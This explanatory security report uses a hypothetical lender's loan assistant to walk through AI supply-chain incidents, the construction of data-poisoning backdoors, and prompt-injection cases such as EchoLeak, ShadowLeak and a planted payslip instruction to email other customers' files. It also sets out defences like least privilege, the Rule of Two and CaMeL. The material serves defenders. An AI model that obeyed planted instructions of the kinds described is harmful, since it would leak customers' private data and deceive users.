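An attacker who takes control of an assistant, for example through hidden text in a document, can use it to deceive the user. The applicant might see a link to a fake login page, a recommendation for a fraudulent debt adviser or a request to "confirm" a password. These appear in the lender's own chat window, in the same fluent style as the genuine answers, so the applicant has little reason to suspect them.

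Ordinary users can't easily catch such deception, even by reading carefully. Even an unintentional error can sound convincing, as in the credit explanation that Pratama and Tseng audited. An applicant who types a password into the chat also exposes it to anyone reading the traffic at the model's host. Attackers in the Dragos experiment were trying out stolen keys there within hours.

The lender can make the most dangerous messages ineffective. Its interface can make links clickable only if they lead to the lender's own pages, block any reply that asks for a password, and tell applicants at sign-in that the assistant never needs one. The Frontier Model Forum describes a related safeguard in which software stops an agent from automatically opening web addresses that are not already publicly indexed, which prevents an attacker from hiding stolen data in a made-up address. None of these filters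 would reliably catch a sentence such as "Call our fraud team on this number", so the interface should also permanently show the lender's real phone number outside the area where the model writes.

Marking untrusted content helps too. If the assistant quotes a payslip, the interface can put the quotation in a separate box labelled "From the document you uploaded". The interface has to draw the box and label itself, because an attacker who controls the model's text could imitate any label the model writes.

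### When people stop reading warnings

Putting a warning on anything risky and letting the user decide can fail when most of the warnings are false alarms. Suppose the lender's software shows a warning with 5% of its replies, or 50,000 times a year, and 100 of those replies are real attacks. Only one warning in 500 would be for a real attack. It would be reasonable for applicants to learn to dismiss the warnings, but they would probably dismiss the real one as well.

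The same applies when a system asks for permission before acting. The Frontier Model Forum recommends confirmation for high-stakes or irreversible actions, but it leaves open whether approvals that users "passively click through" create only an illusion of oversight. It also notes that users differ in their ability to judge an agent's risks. A first-time borrower may not understand a permission request that is clear to an engineer.

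The lender should remove risks where it can and reserve warnings for rare, costly decisions, such as a change to the bank account that will receive the loan. That warning should state the consequence: "The $9,000 will go to an account ending 4417, which you added today." One-time permissions can also limit the damage from a careless click. If an applicant lets the assistant read a bank statement once, the permission should end when that task is done.

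Staff get tired of prompts as well. In the arrangement described earlier, an employee confirms 20,000 income changes a year, nearly all honest. The lender can test these checks by adding 200 false changes and reversing them later. If staff catch only 100, the human check stops half of such errors, and the lender should rank the payslip threat on that basis.

### Monitoring conversations without exposing them

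The lender can notice an account thief, a planted instruction or an applicant in danger only by examining conversations that applicants may regard as private. Chat & Ask AI exposed messages in which some users asked about suicide. An operator that examines nothing can't direct such users to help. But these messages could do great harm if they leaked, and a monitoring system may create another copy of them.

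Security monitoring can also break a promise not to retain data. According to the Chinese version of *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, security monitoring at the Chinese AI company MiniMax logged links from requests marked for zero retention, which a customer would reasonably have expected the company not to keep. Once a record exists, other people can ask for it. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) warns that others can access chats through workplace tools and legal proceedings.

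The case against monitoring is strongest where operators store everything and let many employees read it. The lender can instead have software check each message as it arrives and save a separate copy only if the message triggers an alert. But if the software wrongly flagged 1% of messages, staff could still have to read 10,000 harmless ones a year. An attack spread over many innocent-looking messages might never trigger an alert, and investigators who learn of a new attack six months later would find most of the relevant chats gone. The Frontier Model Forum lists privacy-preserving monitoring as an unsolved problem in agent security.

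For this lender, automatic checks with limited human access are still better than either extreme. It handles money and identity documents, so it needs some monitoring, but few of its conversations will be useful to an investigator after 90 days. Before applicants start typing, it should tell them in plain words that software checks their messages and that staff may read the ones it flags.

### The lender's settings

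The lender keeps what it needs to explain a decision and deletes most of the rest. It would have to check its retention periods against the law where it operates.

| Data | How long the lender keeps it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat messages | 90 days |
| Messages that led to a change in an applicant's record | As long as the loan file |
| Uploaded payslips and bank statements | In the loan file only, with no copy in the chat log |
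| Conversations that triggered an alert | Until staff close the case, then one year |
| Action records, without the contents of documents | As long as the loan file |

If an applicant disputes a refusal two years later, the lender can still show which payslip the assistant read, what the assistant changed and what the applicant had asked for. The lender can't reproduce a casual question about opening hours, but it has no reason to do so.

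Identity checks become stricter as the possible harm increases. A visitor who has not signed in gets general answers about lending policy. An applicant who has signed in can see the status of their own application. Before the assistant displays a document or changes a phone number, email address or bank account, the account software sends a code to a phone number that has been on file for at least 30 days. The language model never decides whether someone has passed the check, so nobody can pass by persuading it. Applicants who have lost their phone prove their identity to a member of staff instead, which takes longer. Because a fraudster could deceive that employee, the same employee can't also approve a payout that day.

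Every chat window on the lender's site has a button for reaching a person. On McHire, the researchers' job application stalled after the personality test, and they could only wait for someone to review it. They had first noticed the site because people on Reddit complained about the bot's nonsensical answers, so the lender sends complaints about strange replies to its security team as well as to customer service.

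The software also hands a conversation to staff when an applicant disputes a refusal, reports a possible scam or fails an identity check twice. Staff see the original messages beside the assistant's summary, in case the summary is wrong. If 2% of messages need a person and each takes five minutes, the work comes to about 1,670 hours a year, a little less than one full-time job. An applicant who mentions suicide immediately sees a crisis line's number, at any hour.

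## Checking models, data and outside components before use

The lender buys or downloads most of the software that enforces these settings, and an attacker who corrupts one outside component can reach everyone who uses it. *SoK*, a survey of AI in critical infrastructure by Thapa and colleagues, defines an AI system's supply chain as everything needed to build and run it, from data sources to cloud providers and update channels.

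### What an operator takes on trust

An operator that adopts a model trusts that nobody has trained hidden behaviour into it and that the file contains only a model. Files in pickle, a common Python format, can also contain commands that run when someone loads the file, and attackers have uploaded such files to public model libraries. Adopting a dataset means trusting everyone who wrote it, and most of those people are strangers if the text comes from the public web.

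An operator who uses a software package trusts that the published version matches the source code, and that the same is true of every other package it depends on. In September 2026, attackers put malware that stole developers' credentials into packages for MemOS, open-source software that gives agents a memory (Zanki, 2026, *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*).

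A tool server is a program that offers tools to agents over a standard connection. The operator trusts each tool to do what its description promises and nothing else. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can publish malicious tools under names similar to those of real tools, and that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. Skills, which are add-ons for agents, carry a similar risk. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers copied existing skills and added code to steal credentials later. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million downloads.

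A connected service often holds a key to the operator's own data, so the operator also trusts the supplier to guard that key.

### How data poisoning works

To poison a language model, an attacker chooses a behaviour and a word or phrase to trigger it. The attacker then writes documents in which the behaviour follows the trigger and publishes them where developers collect training text. If the documents get past the developer's filters, the model learns this hidden connection, called a backdoor, and behaves normally until someone types the trigger. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) also covers attacks through fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task), human feedback and the documents a model retrieves.

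In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which tested researchers' earlier assumption that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of its training data. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. In the main comparison, the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

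Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens, so the model learned to write gibberish after the trigger. To measure the effect, the researchers had each model continue 300 clean passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the continuations. A rise of 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed.

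For the largest model, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An earlier experiment poisoned 0.1% of the data, which for this model would mean about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to what a lender might do itself. They trained an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples when there were 100,000 clean ones as when there were 1,000.

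The experiment is a good reason not to rely on a model's size for protection, but it does not show that 250 documents would compromise a leading commercial model. Many of those models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to create more harmful backdoors, such as ones that bypass safety rules. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the safety training that developers add before release. In a related test, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German weakened as training continued on clean text. The researchers also put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, but Anthropic considers getting them into a real training set the attacker's main difficulty.

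### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites. Its maker, Salesloft, lets customers connect it to other services, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. Those connections used OAuth tokens, digital keys that let one service use another without a password.

An attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing code, from March to June 2025, according to investigators' findings on Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. The attacker then entered Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the attacker used the tokens between August 8 and 18 to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords and cloud keys. Google knew of more than 700 potentially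 affected organisations, according to CyberScoop.

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, published a detailed account of the attack. The attacker first logged in to its Salesforce account on August 12 and spent several days counting records and learning the system's limits. On August 17, the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare learned of the problem on August 23. It found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them, but saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

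Inspecting Drift's software before adopting it would not have prevented this, because customers had received the genuine product from a known supplier. Accepting the token only from Drift's internet addresses could have helped. Drift's legitimate traffic came from a known list of addresses, and Clari/Salesloft lists both addresses in Cloudflare's account as malicious, so the restriction would have blocked those logins. An attacker inside Drift's cloud environment might still have found a way around it.

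### LiteLLM, March and October 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program call language models from many companies in the same way. Developers install it 15 to 20 million times a week, according to the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages.

On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. The code searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The attackers appear to have got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its own software. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) lists three causes: LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a specific version, the scanner ran in the same environment as the release tools, and that environment held long-lived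 publishing credentials. A compromised Trivy could read those credentials, and the attackers used them to upload packages directly to PyPI without altering the source code on GitHub.

LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure fits the evidence better. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads, but the usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute would produce only about 68,000 in 40 minutes. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installs automatically fetched the newest version. Users who had locked their installs to an earlier version were not affected, nor were those who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software.

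LiteLLM responded with isolated build environments, signed Docker images and a move to short-lived credentials. Attackers still succeeded again in October, using stolen GitHub tokens both to submit and to approve malicious packages, according to Arghire (2026, *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*). The malicious version, 1.107.0, stole credentials through code that Python runs at startup (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*).

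### Source, signature and hash

The lender should first confirm that a component comes from a source it knows. This check catches lookalike packages and tools, but it would have missed both LiteLLM attacks because the malicious versions appeared in the right registry under the right name.

A hash is a short value calculated from a file, and changing the file changes the hash. Comparing a downloaded file's hash with the one the supplier published shows whether someone altered the file after publication. This doesn't help if the attacker can also change the published hash, or if the supplier's original file was malicious.

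A digital signature shows that whoever holds the supplier's private key signed the file. If LiteLLM's users had checked signatures in March, and LiteLLM had kept its signing key away from the build system, the attackers' uploads would have failed the check. But an attacker who controls the release process can produce a valid signature. Systems that verify the publisher also have flaws. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes one that exposed over 1,500 packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry.

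A valid signature proves where a model came from, but not that it has no backdoor. A developer who unknowingly trained a model on poisoned documents would sign it in good faith. Testing a model with suspicious words also helps little. In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, models usually behaved normally even when a prompt contained words that closely resembled the trigger.

### Safe file formats

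The safetensors format stores a model's numbers and their labels, with no commands to run. If the lender uses it instead of pickle, the model file can't run malicious code, even if someone has stolen a trusted supplier's account. It doesn't remove backdoors, because those are in the numbers. Some models also come with separate Python code, which the lender should review or refuse to run.

### Fixed versions and component inventories

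Fixing a version means the lender's software installs the same release until someone deliberately changes it. If the lender had instead rebuilt its software once a day, at a random time, with the newest LiteLLM, it would have had about an 11% chance of installing the malware in March. PyPI recommends a lock file, which records each package's hash as well as its version number.

A fixed version can still contain malware that was there when the lender chose it, and it keeps old security flaws until somebody updates it. Fixing the version also works less well for a hosted model, because the supplier may change the model without changing its name.

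A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists every package in a system, including those that other packages brought in. LiteLLM warned that agent frameworks and tool servers could have installed the bad versions without their users asking for LiteLLM. An inventory would let the lender find those versions in minutes instead of having to search its build records, a task for which LiteLLM published scripts.

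The inventory doesn't stop an attack, and an outdated one can give false reassurance. Standard inventories list software but not training data or connected services, so the lender adds its models, datasets, tool servers and access tokens.

### Approved tools and controlled updates

The six agencies recommend restricting agents to a list of approved tools and versions, which the operator checks regularly. This prevents the lender's assistant from picking a stranger's tool because its description sounds useful. The agencies also recommend writing tool descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language. But an approved tool can become malicious later, as the copied skills did, and a supplier can change a tool on its own server without the lender installing anything.

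For software the lender installs itself, PyPI suggests waiting a few days before accepting a new release. A three-day delay would have avoided the March versions of LiteLLM and a related attack on the package telnyx, which PyPI stopped after 3 hours and 42 minutes.

A delay helps only if somebody finds the malware before it ends. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from concerned users, and it would receive fewer such reports if everyone waited. Delays also postpone security fixes, which is dangerous because AI agents can exploit known flaws quickly. The lender therefore waits three days before installing ordinary updates, but an engineer reviews and installs urgent fixes the same day.

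### What may enter the document store

The assistant searches a store of lending policies when it answers questions. A false policy there can affect every applicant who asks about it, and an attacker can insert one without access to the model's training. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical electricity company whose assistant relies on a corrupted outside document and recommends an unsafe but plausible action, which a hurried operator accepts.

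The lender lets only two people add policies, and a second person must approve each one. Every document has an owner and an expiry date. Applicants' uploads never enter the shared store. These rules catch unauthorised and outdated documents, but a reviewer may miss a subtle error or hidden text that gives instructions to the model.

### How provenance records support explanations

A provenance record shows where the components and information behind an output came from. It lets the lender say which model version produced an answer and which documents that model received, whether an investigator or an applicant is asking. For one disputed application, the record might look like this:

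| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Payslip | Uploaded by the applicant on March 3, with the file's hash |
| Document-reading tool | Version 3.2 |
| Lending policy | "Proof of income", version 12, approved on February 10 |
| Language model | Supplier's name and version |
| Scoring model | Version 7, trained on data up to January 31 |

Suppose a false policy stays in the store for a week while the assistant handles about 19,200 messages. If the assistant retrieved the policy for 1% of them, the lender can identify about 190 answers to correct instead of rereading them all. The lender can also truthfully tell those applicants that the assistant had received a false document.

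Like a citation, the record doesn't prove that the model relied on the document. To check, the lender could rerun the question several times with and without the false policy and compare the answers.

The lender gives applicants the relevant policy and the date of their payslip. It keeps the rest of the record for engineers and auditors, because applicants don't need it and exact software versions would help an attacker look for known flaws.

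### Checking the scoring model

The lender trained this model itself, so the main outside components are the software library and the training data. The lender keeps the library at a fixed version, saves the model in a format that cannot run commands, and signs the finished file. The production server loads only files with that signature, so an intruder cannot swap in another model without being able to sign it.

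Poisoning is harder to rule out because applicants supply much of the data. A group of fraudsters could take out 40 loans of $1,000, all naming the same small employer, and repay them with $4,000 in interest. Every training record would still be a real loan from the lender's own database. If the retrained model then treated that employer as a sign of low risk, the group could take out 20 loans of $9,000, default on them and keep the $180,000.

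Before using a retrained model, the lender scores the same 5,000 past applications with the old and new versions and investigates any group of applicants whose scores have changed sharply. If feature attributions show that an employer's name suddenly lowers many applicants' risk scores, an analyst should find out why. The lender also records where each income figure came from, so that if a document reader proves faulty, it can remove that reader's figures and retrain the model.

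### Checking an outside document-reading tool

Suppose a supplier offers a tool that reads payslips and returns the applicant's income. The lender can run it as a package on its own servers or send payslips to the supplier's service. The lender chooses the package because it can then lock the version and block the tool's access to the internet. Malware like that in LiteLLM could still run, but it would have no direct way to send stolen secrets out.

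The tool receives one payslip at a time and has no passwords or access to the customer database. If the lender used the hosted service instead, it would send each payslip without giving the supplier a token for the lender's records. A Drift-style theft from the supplier could then expose the payslips it held, but the attacker could not use the supplier's access to reach the lender's other files.

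Before each update, the lender runs the new version on 200 payslips with known incomes. If the update misreads 1% of payslips at random, this test has about an 87% chance of finding at least one error. If it misreads one in 10,000, the chance is about 2%. The test would miss a backdoor that responds only to a particular mark unless a test payslip carried that mark, so an employee still confirms each income change against the original document.

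## Limiting the damage when an assistant is deceived

An employee who confirms each income change can catch a false figure, but the lender's assistant also opens files and sends emails without anyone checking. If hidden text in a payslip deceives the model, the attacker can use every tool the assistant has. The lender can make such deception rarer but cannot rule it out, so it needs a design in which a deceived assistant can do little harm.

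### Why instructions and data get mixed up

In SQL injection, the flaw behind the attack in Argentina, a database runs a visitor's text as a command. Developers can remove the flaw with parameterised queries. In these queries, the website sends the database a command with a blank in it, such as "find the customer named ___", and sends the visitor's text separately. The command is already fixed by then, so the database can only look the text up as a name.

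A language model processes its instructions and any document it reads, such as a payslip, as one sequence of tokens, with no separate place for the document's text. Developers can train the model to favour the operator's instructions, and they can mark where a document begins and ends. Both measures make the model less likely to obey a sentence in the payslip, but neither guarantees that it won't.

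On December 8, 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's NCSC, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers may never fully remove prompt injection. The post calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because developers can only make it harder to confuse, whereas they can fix an ordinary confused deputy. An operator should therefore assume that an attacker who deceives the model can use its tools directly. If the operator can't accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

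This argument is based on how current models work, so it isn't a proof, and a future design might separate the two kinds of text. It also applies only to the model. Ordinary software around the model can still enforce firm limits. David C recommends relying mainly on such software and is wary of filters that block known attack phrases, because attackers can reword an attack endlessly.

Reducing an attack's success rate helps less than it seems to, because attackers can try again. Suppose the assistant obeys text hidden in a payslip once in 200 attempts on average. An attacker who uploads 200 such payslips has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent.

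### EchoLeak: from an email to exposed files

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. The security company Aim Security discovered it. To exploit it, an attacker only had to send an email, and the victim didn't have to click anything. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how the attack got past Microsoft's defences.

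| What happened | Safeguard | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider's email entered Copilot's input | A classifier that looks for prompt injection | It missed the instructions |
| Copilot followed the email and gathered internal data | Separation between outside text and company data | Nothing effective kept them apart |
| Copilot put the data into a web address in its output | Software that removes unsafe links | It missed this way of writing a link |
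| The address loaded automatically | A list of approved domains | An approved Microsoft service passed the request to the attacker |

The last failure matters most to the lender because a list of approved domains seems like a firm limit. The list controlled which service Copilot's page could contact, but not where that service would send the data next.

Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known attacks on customers. The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025. A hidden instruction in an email could make the agent search the user's inbox and visit an attacker's web address. Because the request came from the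 service's servers, a company monitoring its employees' browsers and computers might not have detected it. The lender's rule about clickable links in the chat window would not stop such a request either.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises the company's report. In June, an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. In September, they posed as recruiters and persuaded a second engineer to download a coding assignment that contained malware.

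On October 20, the attackers used the second engineer's computer to access an internal AI tool, then used the tool to compromise the computers of the first engineer and a third engineer. The first engineer's computer held a token for deploying containers (packaged programs that run on a company's servers). Nine days later, the attackers used the token from the third engineer's computer to run a malicious script against the service that authorises wallet payments. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted by November 3.

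Binance has since rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls. Muncaster does not explain what the attackers made the tool do, and does not mention prompt injection. The attackers may have deceived the model, or they may have used permissions that the tool or the second engineer already had.

*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were* Vibe Coding (Landymore, 2026) links the theft to "vibe coding", or having AI write software from a description. In June, the first engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool when a malicious advertisement led to the tampered download. But Binance caught that infection, and the tool the attackers used in October was a different, internal one.

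Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that Binance's internal AI tool was the only new element of the attack. The other steps, including the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and the overly broad deployment permission, required no AI. He also calls this the first large incident in which the public record shows attackers using a victim's own AI tool.

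Segal's argument fits the published sequence of events. But the attackers also needed the deployment token to reach the wallets, so the newest step was not necessarily the most important. Segal's main advice is also old-fashioned. Engineers should run unfamiliar code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they delete afterwards. The lender should add its internal AI tools to its threat model and ask what someone using a stolen staff computer could do with each one.

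### A weak design for the lender

Suppose an applicant uploads a PDF payslip and asks the assistant to update the income on file. The last page contains an instruction in white text for the assistant to collect the files of ten other customers and email them to an outside address.

In the weak design, the assistant shares a database account with the lender's reporting software, and that account can read all 50,000 of the year's applications. Its email tool can send any attachment to any recipient. The only protection is an instruction in the system prompt not to share other customers' information.

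The model receives that line and the hidden text together. If it follows the hidden text, it finds ten files and sends them. The database allows the search because the shared account has permission, and the email tool accepts any address. The log shows a routine search and a routine email. The applicant sees only a polite message that the income is now correct.

### Separate identities and least privilege

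As a first improvement, the lender gives the assistant its own account. The log then shows whether the assistant or the reporting software took an action, and the lender can shut off one without stopping the other. For each conversation, the software also issues a credential that names the applicant and expires when the conversation ends. At Binance, the attackers could use one engineer's token from another engineer's computer. A token tied to one machine might have stopped that step.

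Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access needed for its task. To update an income figure, the assistant needs one applicant's file, not 50,000. It can propose the new figure for an employee to enter. It also needs to confirm the request, so the lender replaces the general email tool with one that fills in a standard message and sends it to the address on file.

These limits make the assistant less useful. For example, an applicant can no longer ask it to send a document to an accountant. If one message in 1,000 contained such a request and an employee spent five minutes on each, the extra work would be about 83 hours a year, which is a small burden compared with the risk of letting the assistant send any file to anyone.

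### Checking authorisation at every action

If an assistant has the right to see every file, an applicant can exploit that right, which is known as the confused deputy problem. Ordinary software can prevent this by checking every tool call against the rights of the person the assistant is working for. If the assistant tries to open another customer's file, the software refuses because the applicant has no right to read it.

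The system must check an assistant's permissions before each action. Permission to open a payslip should not let the assistant send an email a minute later.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a good way to test these checks. Researchers inserted the malicious tool call directly into the agent's workflow instead of trying to deceive the model. The outcome then depends mainly on the surrounding software, which is what the lender needs to test if it assumes that someone will eventually deceive the model.

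Authorisation checks that protect other customers from an applicant don't always protect the applicant. Suppose a fake employer sends an applicant a payslip containing hidden instructions to change the phone number on the applicant's account. If the assistant follows them, the check passes because the applicant has the right to change that number, even though the applicant never asked for the change.

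David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level. The lender can't tell who wrote a PDF, so an assistant that has read one should have no more access than a stranger. Taken literally, the rule would stop the assistant from proposing an income figure after reading a payslip. The lender therefore needs a way to use information from a document without letting its text determine the assistant's next action.

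### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025, Meta published a related rule, the "Agents Rule of Two". An agent working without supervision should have at most two of three abilities: processing untrusted input, accessing private data and acting on the outside world. EchoLeak required all three, and the lender's weak design also has them.

The rule is useful in an early design meeting because people can apply it without knowing how any particular attack works. For example, the lender could let the assistant answer questions about a customer's file but prevent it from sending anything outside the chat.

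An agent with only two of the abilities can still do harm. One that reads payslips and edits records could save a false income without seeing any private data beyond the payslip. Splitting the work across sessions can also hide a problem. One session might read a malicious PDF and save a note to memory, and a later session might read the note, open private files and send an email. If the lender counted only the PDF as untrusted, each session would appear to follow the rule.

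### Separating planning from reading

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an agent into two language models: a planner that receives only trusted instructions and decides what to do, and a reader that processes untrusted text but has no tools. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) develops this idea into a system called CaMeL.

CaMeL's planner writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the lender's income request, a simplified plan might look like this:

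```
payslip = open_upload(application)
income = reader("What is the yearly income?", payslip, answer=number)
propose_income(application, income)
```

The planner writes all three lines before any software opens the payslip. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs them in order. On the second line, the reader receives the whole payslip, including the hidden text, but must return a number. If it returns a request to email files, the interpreter rejects the answer because it has the wrong type. The planner never receives the payslip, so the hidden text cannot add a fourth line.

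*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can affect which of the planned steps the program takes, but it can't add new ones. If the plan said to skip a second payslip for incomes above 40,000, the program would still skip it when given a forged figure of 60,000. CaMeL doesn't detect false data, so an employee still has to compare the income with the document.

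CaMeL also assumes that the user's own request is trustworthy, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) criticises. This is a poor assumption for the lender, because a dishonest applicant can type the malicious request into the chat instead of putting it in the PDF. The planner might then write a plan to open other customers' files, so the lender still needs the authorisation check to stop it.

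### Labels that follow the data

A safe plan can still send the wrong data to the wrong person. To prevent this, CaMeL gives each value a label that records where the value came from and who may see it. This technique is called information-flow control. When the program combines two values, *a* and *b*, into a new value, *c*, the labels combine too:

- Sources(*c*) = Sources(*a*) ∪ Sources(*b*)
- Readers(*c*) = Readers(*a*) ∩ Readers(*b*)

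A value made by combining two others keeps every source of both, but only people who could see both originals may see it. Suppose Ana and the loan staff may read Ana's file, while Ben and the loan staff may read Ben's. If the reader summarises the two files together, only the loan staff may see the summary. The interpreter would not email the summary to Ana, even if it never mentioned Ben by name.

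Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The lender's email policy could require that the recipient be allowed to read everything in the message and that the address not come from an uploaded file. Tallam and Miller suggest a similar label for uploads, which would keep their contents out of irreversible actions unless someone with the right privileges makes an exception.

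Labels can miss indirect leaks. Suppose a program sets a customer's risk to "low" and changes it to "high" only if a payslip mentions a debt. If the payslip mentions no debt, the second instruction never runs, and "low" may keep its original label even though it now reveals something about the payslip. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter misses some such cases. Tallam and Miller describe another leak, in which the number of times a program contacts an outside server depends on a secret, so anyone who can read the server's log can learn about the secret by counting the requests.

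### When one agent instructs another

If the lender later adds a second agent that handles email, protecting each agent with CaMeL would not be enough, because one agent's data can become the other's instructions.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three CaMeL agents. A user asked the first agent to send a summary of some job applicants' information to a colleague, Julie. A second agent fetched the records, one of which contained a planted instruction. The first agent had the records summarised and included the summary in its request to the third agent, which sends messages. The third agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted, and the agent sent the applicants' data to an outside address as well as to Julie.

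The researchers also proved that in any system with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, some request will turn untrusted data into an instruction if the agents can freely pass results to each other.

Multi-CaMeL separates the communication between agents into two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The next planner can read the instructions, but it receives the data under variable names, which it can use in a program without seeing the contents. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. This stopped the few attacks that had succeeded against separately protected agents. The proof of safety covers agents arranged in a hierarchy, but not agents that exchange messages freely or share a memory.

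### How many tasks the protected systems complete

CaMeL prevents an agent from completing some legitimate tasks, and estimates of how many vary widely. Tallam and Miller give an early completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks to which hidden attacks can be added. *AgentSys* (2026) reports 30.0% with CaMeL and 63.5% without any defence, using GPT-4o-mini, a small model. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports 29.9% with CaMeL.

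Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark for managing industrial equipment. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points overall and 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered those two models' rates by less than one further point.

Both sets of results come from researchers with some stake in the outcome. *AgentSys* and *SecureClaw* present competing designs, and one of Peters-Gill's co-authors, Ilia Shumailov, helped create CaMeL. The results also depend on the setup, because CaMeL's planner has to know what form each tool's output will take before it sees any output, and Peters-Gill and colleagues added those descriptions for every tool. A strong current model will probably lose less than the lowest figures suggest, but the loss is still substantial.

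Most failures occur because the planner has to commit to a plan too early. If an applicant uploads a bank statement instead of a payslip, an ordinary agent can change its approach, but a CaMeL agent can continue only if its plan allowed for that mistake. The lender's tasks are repetitive, so its engineers can write and test plans for the common ones in advance. If 13% of 20,000 income requests a year still failed and each failure took an employee five minutes to handle, the extra work would be about 217 hours.

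Newer designs complete more tasks but are less certain to stop attacks. SecureClaw lets the model choose each step after seeing the previous result. It completed 60.8% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, about twice CaMeL's share in the same comparison. Four of 629 attacks succeeded against SecureClaw, and none succeeded against CaMeL. *Kairos* (2026) describes a system that completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7% for an unprotected agent, and stopped most attacks. On a set of open-ended tasks, it did almost as well as the unprotected agent when there were no attacks, but its completion rate fell to 37.1% under attack, compared with 55.5% for the unprotected agent.

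Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that a version of CaMeL for such agents used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. A version based on Fides, another system with information-flow labels, used 29.6 times as many because it called the planner again at every step. Even with extra checks, the CaMeL version could not reliably distinguish a fake cookie banner from a real one.

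These results all come from benchmarks, not from assistants serving real customers. The lender's assistant should follow a fixed plan for any task that involves customers' files, because a leak cannot be undone. It can have more freedom when it answers questions about lending policy, where it needs no private data and no tools that change anything.

### When human approval helps

Approval helps when requests for it are rare and the approver can see something the software could not assess. For example, an employee can compare a proposed income with a payslip, but can't do much with a box that reads "The assistant wants to send an email. Allow?"

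Tallam and Miller propose three levels of control. The agent can read non-sensitive data after a basic check. Changes within the user's own environment need a quick confirmation if they involve untrusted data. Irreversible or external actions, such as payments, need stronger approval. These levels are meant to reduce the number of approval requests so that users don't approve them reflexively.

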